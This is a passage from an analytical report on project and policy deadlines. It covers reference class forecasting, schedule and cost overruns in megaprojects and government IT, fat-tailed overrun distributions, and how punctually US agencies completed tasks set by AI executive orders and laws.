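A planner can also choose a class that gives the answer they want, or lower the first estimate to offset the uplift. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend writing down in advance which projects qualify, and making a unit separate from the estimating team responsible for the uplift. They admit that nobody knows how much the answer varies when different managers choose the class. A forecaster can roughly gauge this by trying two or three defensible classes. For the 18-month plan, the Hong Kong and international roads give 80% dates about three months apart, a modest difference given that both are at least ten months after the planned date.

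Critics of the theory behind the method, including the project management scholar Peter Love, argue that overruns come more from complexity and honest error than from systematic bias, and that past data cannot capture events nobody has thought of. The forecast does not depend on who is right about bias, because the 80th percentile of past overruns is the same whatever caused them. Past overruns also include the effects of surprises that nobody had listed, as in Kahneman's curriculum project. The critics' objection is stronger for surprises of a new kind, or larger than any in the class. For example, data from eighteen missile programmes provide very little information about the chance of an overrun above 174%.

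Managers worry most that a reserve will be spent because it exists. The historian C. Northcote Parkinson made the general point in the 1950s, and it applies to time as much as to money, so a team given 31 months may well take all of them. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors found no strong evidence of this in Hong Kong, where half the projects underspent the estimate made at Category C. They concede that the pattern is unusual and may reflect local management culture. They also suggest splitting the reserve so that no one person can spend it all. A contract manager could draw on an extra 10%, the project manager on another 10%, and only those in charge of the whole portfolio on the last 20%.

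Funders may also refuse to accept the full uplift. For rail, Flyvbjerg's figures imply adding 40% to the cost for a 50% chance of staying on budget, and 68% for a 90% chance. Cantarelli and colleagues doubt that a public body could ask for $1.68 billion after estimating $1 billion. They fear a compromise uplift of 20% or 30%, which would be too small to cover the likely overrun but large enough to encourage waste.

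Both problems arise only when the forecast changes the plan. An outsider who privately expects an 18-month project to take 23 months does not give the team five more months or need anyone's approval. The method is therefore easier to defend for predicting government dates than for setting them.

The most serious case against the method comes from Denmark. In January 2009 the Danish parliament granted Rail Net Denmark, which runs the country's railway infrastructure, 23.6 billion kroner to replace all of its signalling, a budget the organisation had set using reference class forecasting. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, followed the project over several years. It went to plan at first, but in November 2015 Rail Net Denmark announced that the work was harder than expected. Its chief executive, its chief financial officer and the programme's director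 resigned shortly afterwards. Over the next two years the new managers said they would spend the whole reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and scale back the project's ambitions.

Themsen argues that the method did not and could not make the estimate accurate, because people with their own interests negotiate every estimate, and a statistical correction becomes part of the negotiation. This is a fair warning against treating an uplift as neutral, but a less convincing argument against the method in general. An uplift set for 80% certainty should prove too small one time in five, so one failure proves little. Rail Net Denmark had used the method to estimate cost, so the nine-year delay does not test how well it forecasts time. The case does show that budget figures can be misleading. A project that uses up its reserve and then delivers less than it promised may look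 close to budget in a database, and its understated overrun will make the next forecast too optimistic.

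## How late megaprojects and government IT projects run

Some delay is normal in megaprojects such as dams, railways and power stations, but a nine-year delay like the one in Danish rail signalling is extreme even for them. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019) compared several types of project in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric dam. They measured each schedule from the decision to build to the start of operation.

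| Type of project | Average schedule overrun | Share that ran late |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 65% | 93% |
| Rail | 48% | 80% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 42% | 80% |
| Oil, gas and coal power | 36% | 76% |
| Bridges | 23% | 74% |
| Tunnels | 22% | 50% |
| Wind power | 22% | 64% |
| Roads | 20% | 71% |
| Power transmission | 8% | 12% |
| Solar power | 0% | 22% |

With the average overrun, a nuclear plant planned to take six years takes almost ten. Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that projects do best when they are quick to build and made of repeated parts. A solar farm is made of many identical panels, so its builders soon learn how long the next row will take, while a dam has to be designed for one particular valley. Practice does not fully explain which projects finish on time, though, because governments build roads constantly and 71% of road projects still ran late.

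Delays vary widely around the averages. The dams ran 42% late on average, but the median was 27%, and 6% of them overran by 127% or more. Neither their delays nor their cost overruns have shrunk in 60 years.

Planners who allow for delay can still allow far too little. In 2004 Ontario Power Generation approved a ten-kilometre water tunnel at Niagara, due to open in 2009. Its risk analysis included a 36-week reserve for the tunnelling contract, meant to provide 90% certainty. The tunnel entered service 42 months late, a delay about five times as long as the reserve.

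Delays are more common than overspending in some records. Denmark's national audit office, Rigsrevisionen (2024), found that about 60% of the state's construction and infrastructure projects finished late, while only about 20% went over budget. The late projects finished about two and a half years behind schedule on average.

Average overruns also depend on how they are calculated. Oxford Global Projects' review for the Department for Transport gives rail an average schedule overrun of 28%, against 48% in the table, although Flyvbjerg is a director of that consultancy. The review used 133 railways and excluded the top and bottom 5% from its averages. Its median for rail was 20%. A forecaster who quotes an average for rail without saying how it was calculated could be wrong by a factor of two.

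### Government IT projects

The best-known figures on government IT come from *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012), a study of 1,355 public-sector projects based partly on freedom of information requests to 26 US federal departments. The projects had an average budget of $130 million and an average duration of 35 months. The typical project had no cost overrun and took 24% longer than planned, which is a delay of about seven months on a 28-month plan. However, 18% were outliers that exceeded their budgets by more than 25%, and the median overrun among these was 130%.

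The 24% median delay covers only the 31% of projects whose final cost fell between 30% under budget and 25% over. Another 51% had their budgets cut, by 75% on average, and Budzier and Flyvbjerg give no schedule figure for them. A project that loses most of its budget might finish early in a reduced form or stall for years, so the median delay across all 1,355 projects could be higher or lower than 24%.

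McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects* analysed more than 6,000 IT projects completed between 2001 and 2017 and found that eight in ten public-sector projects ran late, against just over half in the private sector. This is consistent with the 24% figure, which measures how late projects were rather than how many were late. If a typical project runs 24% late, then most projects are late.

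McKinsey also gives an average delay of 46%. It describes this in one place as the average for all IT projects and in another as the average for those that missed their plans. The second description fits the other evidence better. If the 53% of projects that ran late did so by an average of 46% and the rest finished on time, the overall average would be about 24%, close to the 28% that Oxford Global Projects found for 1,318 IT projects worldwide, again leaving out the extremes.

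A Danish study, *Better Than You Think?* (Alami, Østergaard Madsen and Krancher, 2021), examined 54 government IT projects completed between 2011 and 2020. Using measures that Flyvbjerg had established, it found much smaller cost and time overruns than earlier studies had reported.

### Why the figures differ

Project size accounts for part of the gap. *PROGRAM DENMARK* (Svejvig, 2025) presents draft figures that separate projects costing more than 200 million kroner (about €27 million) from smaller ones.

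| Group | Projects with schedule data | Ran late | Median delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish, under 200 million kroner, 2018–2024 | 30 | 16 | 2 months | 18 months |
| Danish, larger, 1996–2017 | 8 | 6 | 18 months | 77 months |
| Danish, larger, 2018–2024 | 6 | 6 | 28 months | 48 months |
| Norwegian, larger, 2001–2021 | 13 | 9 | 14 months | 105 months |

Of the 27 larger projects, 21 (78%) ran late, close to McKinsey's eight in ten, compared with barely half of the smaller ones. Most Danish government IT projects are small. Denmark's national auditors examined 96 that cost about 7.6 billion kroner in total, an average of 79 million each, so the 54 in Alami and colleagues' study were probably mostly small too. Measuring delays in months exaggerates the effect of size, because small projects usually have shorter plans. A two-month delay on a one-year plan is a 17% overrun.

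A government can control a project's cost without controlling its schedule, as Norway has done. Norway requires outside experts to check the cost estimates of large projects, and its IT projects went over budget by only 2% on average. The larger Danish ones went over by 80% to 110%. Yet Norway's projects finished 29 months late on average, about as late as Denmark's. Most of the evidence for reference class forecasting is that it improves budgets, so it is a poor guide to whether the method improves dates.

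How projects are sampled matters at least as much as size. In Oxford Global Projects' worldwide data, the median IT project finished on time and 80% overran by 58% or less. Among the 36 British projects in the same data, the median overrun was 51%, and 80% overran by 140% or less. Sampling probably explains much of the gap. The worldwide set covers companies as well as governments, and a company that keeps good records and agrees to share them probably runs its projects better than one that does not. When Flyvbjerg's team asked 367 firms for data for a later study, only 29 agreed. By contrast, Budzier and Flyvbjerg's 2012 sources included reports by government auditors, who have reason to look hardest at projects in trouble.

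Older research varies just as widely. Budzier and Flyvbjerg's working paper *Double Whammy* (2013) reviews ten studies of software estimation, which found an average schedule overrun of 22%, and a survey of IT professionals reporting on their own work, which suggested about 7%.

The large international figures are also not fully independent, because the 2012 study, McKinsey's analysis and the review for the Department for Transport all draw on data that Flyvbjerg, Budzier and their consultancy gathered. Agreement between them is therefore weak confirmation. The Danish and Norwegian researchers collected their own data, which makes their samples more valuable than their small size suggests.

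Finally, the studies measure delays from a later point than the day a minister first names a date. Rigsrevisionen's *The decision-making phase in government IT projects* (2020) found that Danish ministries spent 17 months on average between launching an IT project and starting to develop the system. In that time they changed the budgets and schedules of most of the 96 projects, usually to add money and postpone completion. Measuring from the final go-ahead, as Flyvbjerg's team does, leaves out those postponements, so measuring from the first public date will show longer delays for the same projects.

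Critics of Flyvbjerg object to any use of early baselines. According to TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui distinguish his view from one that attributes overruns to changes in scope between a project's conception and its completion. If a ministry doubles what a system has to do, the first deadline was set for a different system. This is a reasonable defence of the project's managers, but anyone who relied on the first deadline still had to wait. Scope can also shrink. A later version of the Danish study, *Government IT Projects* (2022), suggests that cutting scope may have helped some projects finish on time, so Denmark's good record may partly consist of smaller systems that met their deadlines.

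### Fat tails in cost

If nine projects finish on budget and one costs nine times its budget, the average cost is 1.8 times budget, although none of the ten comes near that figure. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are far more common than under a normal curve, and those outcomes pull the average away from the typical result.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares planned and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects in government and business. The median ratio of actual to planned cost was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. The largest ratio was 280, for a small workflow system that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

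They found that the upper end of the distribution follows a power law. Above some threshold *x*₀, the share of projects whose ratio exceeds *x* is

(*x* / *x*₀)^−(α − 1)

where a lower α means a fatter tail. For cost, the best fit was a threshold of 2 and an α of 2.3. So among projects that cost more than twice their budget, about 41% cost more than four times their budget, and 16% cost more than eight times. Each doubling of the overrun removes the same proportion of the remaining projects. Under a normal curve the share would fall faster and faster, and an overrun of eight times would practically never happen.

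The formula also shows why the mean is a poor guide. Among projects that exceed twice their budget, the median final cost is 3.4 times the budget, but the mean is 8.7 times because a few enormous overruns pull it up. Here α is between 2 and 3, so the distribution has a finite mean but no finite variance, and one more extreme overrun can sharply change the average of even a large sample. For thresholds between about 7 and 19 times the budget, the estimated α falls below 2, so there is no finite mean either.

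Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026) compared 23 types of project in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* and found that only IT had a cost tail fat enough to imply an infinite mean. In practice, this means that the average of past overruns keeps growing as the sample does, so it cannot serve as a forecast. The median and 80th percentile are much more stable, because neither changes if the worst project cost a hundred times its budget instead of ten.

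One explanation for the tail, from the 2022 study, is that parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one can spread. The researchers simulated a system of 300 components, about half of them with no dependents and one with 75. In each of 5,000 runs, they gave a random component a cost overrun and passed it on to every component that depended on it, directly or indirectly. The project totals followed a power law with an α of 2.5, close to the real one. The simulation shows that dependencies could produce such a tail, but the researchers allowed a single component to overrun by up to 280 times its cost, so very large overruns were possible before any of them spread.

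### Do schedules have fat tails?

There is less data on schedules than on costs, and extreme overruns are less common. The 2022 study had planned and actual schedules for only 962 projects. A power law with an α of 3.3 also fit the schedule overruns, starting at 8% late. For projects beyond that point, the fit implies that about a quarter took more than twice as long as planned and one in twenty took more than four times as long. It also implies a median of about 1.5 times the planned duration and a mean of 1.9 times. The variance is finite, but only barely, because it would be infinite if α were 3 or lower.

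The researchers compared how well a power law and a lognormal curve, which has a thinner tail, fit the cost data, and the power law fit clearly better. They report no such comparison for schedules. An earlier study by Little, which they cite, examined 106 software projects at one company and concluded that the schedule overruns were lognormal. Those projects took twice as long as estimated on average, and the worst ran almost 700% over. Whichever curve is right, extreme delays are much more common than they would be under a normal curve.

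Among the cost outliers in the 2012 data, the median delay was 41%, against 24% for typical projects. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found that the one in six projects with extreme costs overran their budgets by 200% on average and their schedules by almost 70%. Both studies picked out the projects with the worst costs, which need not be the ones with the worst delays, so these figures may understate how severe delays can be. Of the dams in the Muskrat Falls report, 10% were cost outliers and 6% schedule outliers, but only 2% were both.

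*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), a study for a Swiss energy foundation that was campaigning for larger cost reserves, compared schedule and cost overruns in a pooled sample of nuclear reactors and waste stores. The median overrun was 40% for schedule and 67% for cost. Schedule overruns were also smaller at the 80th percentile (104% against 202%) and the 95th (163% against 427%). However, the worst schedule overrun was 2,200%, compared with 1,900% for cost.

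Time may have a thinner tail than cost because delays can overlap. If teams build two parts of a system at the same time and each part runs six months late, the system is six months late, but the government pays for both delays. A ministry can drop features to meet a date, too. These data sets also usually leave out cancelled projects, which have no finishing date. In May 1996 the UK's Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters signed a £1 billion contract to change how 17 million people collected their benefits. They abandoned the project three years later, when the software was unfinished and the latest forecast put it three years behind schedule.

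Because schedule overruns have fat tails, the longer a project has overrun, the longer the remaining wait is likely to be. Under a normal curve, the expected wait would shrink instead. Under the curve fitted to the 962 schedules, a system planned for 24 months and still unfinished after 36 has an even chance of needing at least another 13 months. If it is still unfinished after 48 months, it has an even chance of needing at least another 17. The curve describes projects that eventually finished, so these waits are probably too short for projects that might be cancelled.

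### Projects now under way

Some governments publish ratings of their ongoing projects. The UK's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority, NISTA (2026), listed 189 major projects as of 31 March 2026. It rated 29 green, 109 amber and 34 red, and the other 17 were exempt. Green means successful delivery is likely, amber means it is feasible but the project faces significant problems, and red means it looks unachievable unless the project's problems are dealt with. The list included 22 information and communications technology projects, which take 10.7 years on average.

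The share of red projects was 18%, up from the 15% that APM's *From transparency to transformation* gives for a year earlier. NISTA attributes the rise mainly to changes in which projects were on the list. More projects left than joined, and most of those leaving were green or amber, including 26 delivered successfully. The red share can therefore rise even if no project gets worse. Later figures will not be directly comparable, because NISTA cut the list to about 80 of the most complex projects on 1 April 2026.

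A rating is a forecast of both cost and time, so it cannot be used as an on-time rate. The official responsible for the project usually gives the rating, unless NISTA has recently reviewed the project. Ratings can also change quickly. According to the Australian government's 2026 portfolio report, the share of top-tier digital investment in projects with medium-high or high confidence of delivery rose from 39.4% to 74.2% in a year. Over the same period, the average budget of the lower-confidence projects in that tier almost halved. Because so much of the money is in a few large projects, better ratings for one or two of them could explain much of the change.

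The US Department of Defense reported that only 35% of its IT projects were within budget in the 2020 financial year, according to the 2022 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues. That figure, like almost all the data in this section, predates AI agents that can do much of the programming, and nobody yet has a comparable record of projects built with them.

### Four programmes that ran late

Four well-known programmes show how long a government deadline can keep slipping. They were chosen because they ran late, so they don't show how often this happens. Each ratio measures time from the law or plan that launched the programme, and a date given only as a year counts as the end of that year.

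| Programme | First date | What happened | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Online Access Act | End of 2022 | Unfinished; a 2024 law dropped the deadline | None yet |
| EU Entry/Exit System | 2020 | Phased start in October 2025 | About 2.5 |
| UK Making Tax Digital, income tax | April 2018 | April 2026, for higher incomes first | About 4.4 |
| US REAL ID, at airports | May 2008 | May 2025 | About 6.7 |

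Germany's Online Access Act of 2017 required federal, state and local authorities to offer their services online by the end of 2022. Officials sorted these services into 575 groups, most of which were not available nationwide when the deadline passed. Germany had allocated more than €3 billion to the act and to modernising public registers, according to McKinsey, so money was not the obvious obstacle. The difficulty was that thousands of municipalities run their own systems, and a service that works in one town does not automatically work in the next. Parliament's 2024 amendment set no new general deadline. It gave people a right to online access from 2029, but only to federal services.

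The Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps with digital records, including fingerprints and facial images, for visitors from outside the EU. The EU adopted the law in November 2017 and expected to start in 2020. The date moved to 2022, then to 2023, and then to 10 November 2024. The Commission abandoned that last date a month beforehand because Germany, France and the Netherlands were not ready. The plan required all participating countries to start on the same day, so a delay in one delayed them all. The EU then removed this dependence by changing the law to let countries add border crossings gradually. The phased start began on 12 October 2025, and countries had six months to bring in the system at all their borders.

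Making Tax Digital is the UK tax authority's plan to have businesses keep digital records and report more often. In December 2015 the authority proposed to start with income tax in April 2018, followed by value added tax (VAT) in 2019 and corporation tax in 2020. After objections from businesses and members of parliament, ministers postponed the income tax part in 2017. They later set dates of April 2023, April 2024 and finally April 2026, eight years after the original date, when it would apply only to sole traders and landlords with incomes above £50,000. Computer Weekly's *Whitehall IT projects face complex challenges, Nista report finds* notes that NISTA's first annual report still rated the programme amber. The VAT part began on its original date in April 2019, though only for businesses above the VAT registration threshold. The government abandoned the corporation tax part in 2025.

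The US Congress passed the REAL ID Act in May 2005, following a recommendation of the commission on the 11 September attacks. The Act required federal agencies, from May 2008, to stop accepting state driving licences that did not meet new security standards, including at airport checkpoints. The states had to redesign their licences and recheck the identity of everyone who held one, and some passed laws refusing to take part. The Department of Homeland Security repeatedly postponed enforcement, and the pandemic added further delays. Airport enforcement began on 7 May 2025, 17 years after the original deadline, and travellers without a compliant document could still fly after extra identity checks.

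## How often US agencies meet AI policy deadlines

Writing a report takes far less work than replacing every state's driving licences, so agencies might finish policy tasks closer to schedule than they finished REAL ID. The United States is a good place to check this because its laws and executive orders often set a deadline in days from signature and name the official responsible, and researchers at Stanford University have tracked several AI measures task by task.

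### Deadlines outside AI

A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had met about 14% of the deadlines Congress had set for it. In 2005 Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the EPA had completed most of the actions required by the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, but many of them late.

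The Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled US financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, set deadlines for about 280 rules, which the law firm Davis Polk tracked. By July 2013, three years after the act became law, 279 deadlines had passed and regulators had finished 107 of the rules (38%). A year later they had finished 153 of 280 (55%). Davis Polk classed every finished rule as a deadline "met", but only one more deadline had passed in that year, so at least 45 of the 46 newly finished rules were late. At most about 39% of the rules were on time, and the true share was probably well below that, since some of the first 107 must have been late too. The median rule became final between the act's third and fourth anniversaries, and most of the deadlines fell in its first two years, so the typical delay was probably more than a year.

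Deadlines seem to speed agencies up a little. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), by Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, compared federal rules with and without deadlines and found a modest effect.

Binding rules are slow because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them and prepare for a lawsuit. A report or a new committee needs none of this, so the deadline record for rules is probably too pessimistic a guide to most AI tasks. It is a better guide to the few that try to settle a legal question.

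### The tasks of 2019 and 2020

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined two executive orders and one law. President Trump signed the AI Leadership Order in February 2019 to promote AI research and guide regulation. The Trustworthy AI Order of December 2020 covered the government's own use of AI, and Congress passed the AI in Government Act in the same month. They broke the texts into individual instructions, set aside one that was not yet due, and searched public sources up to November 2022 for evidence on the other 45.

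An instruction counted as done if the result existed, however late it was. It counted as not done if the evidence pointed that way, or if a dated public document had never appeared. The rest counted as unknown, often because nobody had to announce the result. Agencies got the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was ambiguous.

The paper's main text gives 11 finished instructions out of 45, "or roughly 27 percent", but 11 out of 45 is 24%. The appendix tables list 12 as done, seven as not done and 26 as unknown. These add up to 45, and 12 out of 45 is 27%, so the 11 is a slip. The true share done by November 2022 is therefore between 27% and 84%, depending on how many of the 26 were done.

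Nineteen of the 45 had no deadline, so they say nothing about punctuality. The appendix allows a separate count of the other 26.

| Measure | Dated tasks due | Done, even if late | Unknown | Not done | Lower and upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 45% to 91% |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 11 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 18% to 82% |
| AI in Government Act | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
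| All three | 26 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 27% to 73% |

These bounds include late deliveries. The on-time rate is lower, because at least three of the seven finished tasks were late. A White House committee delivered a report on cloud computing for AI research about 16 months late. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, had 180 days to issue a memo on how agencies should regulate AI and took about 645, an overrun ratio of 3.6. A notice asking the public how to improve access to federal data came about two months late. At most four of the 26 tasks (15%) are confirmed as on time. If every task whose status is unknown was on time, the rate would be at most 62%.

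Lawrence and colleagues could not establish whether the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, had met one requirement of the Trustworthy AI Order: to list the government's staff rotation programmes and work out how they could bring in more AI experts. Later evidence shows that it had not. GAO audited agencies' AI work in December 2023 and made 35 recommendations for meeting existing requirements. *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (GAO, 2025) reports that agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025, including the one to produce this list. Counting the list as a miss lowers the upper bound on delivery by November 2022 from 73% to 69%. One case cannot show how the other 11 unknown cases turned out, but it is a reason to put the true figure nearer the bottom of the range than the top.

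All four dated duties in the AI in Government Act went undone:

- The personnel office owed Congress a plan for a new federal job category for AI specialists by May 2021.
- OMB owed agencies a memo on buying and using AI by October 2021.
- Agencies owed the public their plans for following that memo by April 2022.
- The personnel office had to create the job category and estimate each agency's need for AI staff by July 2022.

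These four failures are closer to two, because agencies could not plan how to follow a memo that did not exist, and the personnel office had not finished planning the job category it was supposed to create. Counting all four as independent evidence would make the record look worse than it is. In May 2023 the White House promised a draft of the memo for that summer, but OMB published the draft in November and the final version in March 2024, about two years and five months after the deadline in the act.

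OMB's late memo on regulating AI also moved a deadline, from early 2020 to May 2021, because agencies with regulatory powers had 180 days from its publication to post plans. Of the 41 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues thought the requirement covered, five had posted a plan by November 2022. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" under every heading. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 laws that let it regulate AI and 32 sets of information it was already collecting. A scorer who only checks whether a plan exists would score both departments the same.

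Agencies also had to publish lists of their AI uses by March 2022. Lawrence and colleagues checked 220 agencies that November and found no list for 168 of them (76%). Some may have had no AI to list, so the researchers narrowed the check to 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using or considering AI. Of those, 23 (47%) had published nothing. The Department of Homeland Security published a list but left out a facial recognition system that its border agency uses on travellers, even though the border agency had a public website about it.

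Lawrence and colleagues attribute the record mainly to a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, and say unclear instructions made the problem worse. Nobody had published a list of the agencies that owed plans, and a member of the responsible committee did not answer their request for one. The researchers cite an earlier analysis of 22,000 regulations, which found that vacant leadership posts, too few staff and heavy workloads held back presidents' priorities. They concede that agencies may miss AI deadlines no more often than other deadlines, and that few studies allow a direct comparison. The EPA and Dodd-Frank figures support that caution, since neither record is clearly better than the AI one.

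### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI, on 30 October 2023. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) counted 150 requirements in it, many due within 90, 180, 270 or 365 days. The White House reported at these milestones that agencies had met every deadline.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) checks the first claim, which covered 21 requirements due by 28 January 2024. The researchers found evidence beyond the White House's own fact sheet, such as an agency announcement or independent reporting, for 11 of the 21. They judged eight to be in progress because the agency had finished only part of the task, the evidence was vague or the task called for continuing work. The remaining two both concerned groups and consultations at the Department of Transportation, and the researchers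 found nothing specific about them outside the fact sheet.

The same 21 tasks therefore have three success rates. The White House reported 100%. The Stanford researchers initially announced 90%, counting tasks still in progress as successes. Their later overview, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, counts only fully confirmed tasks and gives 52%. By the 180-day mark, the White House claimed that agencies had met 69 requirements, and the researchers could confirm 49 (71%). The increase from 52% to 71% does not necessarily mean that agencies had become more punctual, because evidence for the first 21 tasks had three more months to appear.

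The unconfirmed tasks here were probably completed more often than those in the earlier study, because the White House had publicly listed each one as complete, while nobody had vouched for the 26 unknown instructions from 2019 and 2020. There were also good reasons to keep some of the work secret. The Department of Homeland Security did not publish agencies' assessments of the risks AI poses to power grids and other critical infrastructure, since naming the agencies that were behind could help an attacker. The true rate at 180 days is therefore likely to be well above the 71% floor, although the White House was reporting on its own work.

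The White House also judged generously whether agencies had met their deadlines. In July 2024 it announced that agencies were ahead of schedule and had met all their deadlines for the 26th of that month. Axios listed the milestones, and one was a set of draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of AI models, which the US AI Safety Institute had released for public comment. The Commerce Department had finished its report on AI models with publicly available weights but had not yet published it, which may have been enough to satisfy a duty to report to the president.

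Even with these discounts, the order's record is much better than that of 2019 and 2020. Stanford's researchers checked Biden's order within weeks of each milestone, while agencies in the earlier study had between four months and more than three years to finish the dated tasks. The researchers credit clearer definitions, named officials, reporting requirements, and the attention the first study attracted, including hearings in Congress. The tasks may also have been easier. The early achievements included two new task forces and seven requests for information or comments, which an agency can produce without making difficult decisions.

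Trump revoked the order with one signature on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Axios had suggested in July 2024 that finishing most of the tasks before a Trump presidency would make the order much harder to repeal, and particular results may be harder to undo. OMB's memo on government use of AI, which had arrived 29 months late, was replaced after about a year.

### Trump's orders of 2025

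As of July 2025, GAO had counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements in five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. It described the requirements but did not assess whether agencies had met them. Trump's first AI orders of 2025 included four tasks with deadlines and clear public outcomes.

| Task | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OMB to revise two memos on using and buying AI | 24 March 2025 | Issued 3 April, 10 days late |
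| White House advisers to write an AI Action Plan | 22 July 2025 | Published 23 July, 1 day late |
| Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting American AI | 21 October 2025 | Launched that day, with a request for public comments |
| OMB to tell agencies how to buy "unbiased" AI models | 20 November 2025 | Issued 11 December, 21 days late |

On a strict definition, one of the four was on time, and that one began by asking the public how the programme should work. The advisers only had to submit the Action Plan to the president, so they may also have met their deadline privately. None of the delays was long. The last deadline fell eight days after a 43-day government shutdown ended, and the shutdown probably caused part of the delay in meeting it.

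The Action Plan is much harder to score for timeliness because it recommends more than 90 actions to federal agencies but gives almost none of them a deadline. The dated tasks came from three executive orders that Trump signed the day the plan was released. The last two tasks in the table come from two of those orders.

The Genesis Mission order of 24 November 2025 required the Department of Energy to build a computing platform that would use AI to speed up scientific research. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify computing resources, 120 days to choose an initial set of data and models, and 240 days to review the robotic laboratories it could use. It had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one of the challenges.

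Most of these tasks end in a list or review that stays inside the government. The department published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, 20 days after the first deadline, but the order required it only to send the list to the White House, which it may have done on time. A scorer has to mark such tasks as unknown unless the department discloses when it finished them. It is easier to observe whether the department meets the August deadline, but the result depends on what counts as a working version. The department could meet the deadline with a small demonstration, years before most scientists can use the platform.

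### The order on state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aimed to discourage states from regulating AI. It gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave three other bodies 90 days for work that would pressure the states in other ways.

| Task | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January |
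| Commerce Department to publish a review identifying "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished on 24 April |
| National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to set conditions on leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Partial notice on 3 September |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when consumer protection law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposal on 1 July, open to comments until 31 July |
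| Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws | Countdown not started on 24 April |
| White House advisers to recommend a federal law | None | Published in March 2026 |

One of the four tasks that had fallen due was on time. Whitford and Miller (2026) reported on 12 March, in *Trump deadlines to discourage state AI laws come and go*, that uncertainty meant companies had to keep their compliance plans flexible. In April, none of the three items due in March had appeared, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines*. A White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months. The FTC's spokesman wrote that its statement would come out "very soon", and it came out ten weeks later.

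The order called for a policy statement within 90 days, and the FTC took 202 days to propose one. The FTC's notice (2026) invited comments on the proposal until the end of July. The overrun ratio is 2.2 for the draft and will be higher for a final statement. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, wrote that the statement complied with the order, which is reasonable if the question is whether the agency responded, not whether it met the deadline.

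A deadline can be replaced more than once, as happened with guidance on federal broadband money. Congress had funded a programme to connect homes without fast internet, and about $20 billion was left after states had planned their networks. The NTIA, which runs the programme, was to decide how states could use the money and which states' AI laws would disqualify them. On 6 March, five days before the guidance was due, the agency postponed it to review a large volume of comments and hear from state officials again, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). On 22 April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised it "over the next two months", according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD 'Non Deployment Funds'* (2026). On 30 June the head of the agency told a House subcommittee that it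 would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

The notice of 3 September assigned some of the money to a new round of bidding and left other uses to a future update (Neenan, 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). The next day, NTIA indicated that the remaining guidance would not come soon (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States were still waiting at the end of September (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). Measured against the March date, even the partial notice was 176 days late.

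The missing Commerce review held up other work. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* says that under the order, Commerce first identifies state laws and can then refer them to the Justice Department's task force. The Federal Communications Commission's 90-day deadline also runs from Commerce's list, so the commission could not miss it before Commerce finished the list. A count of missed deadlines would therefore exclude the commission, even though companies waiting for a national standard would still face the delay.

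The Justice Department did not need the list to oppose a state law. In August 2026 it filed a statement supporting Elon Musk's company xAI in a lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The filing pursued the order's aim, but the order's first deadline covered only the creation of the task force. By June, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

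### What separates punctual tasks from late ones

Of the eight dated tasks in the last two tables, agencies launched two on time, the task force and the export programme. White House offices finished three documents between one day and three weeks late. The three tasks that would clarify states' legal or financial position ran much later. A proposal was 112 days late, a partial notice was 176 days late, and Commerce's review was at least 44 days late.

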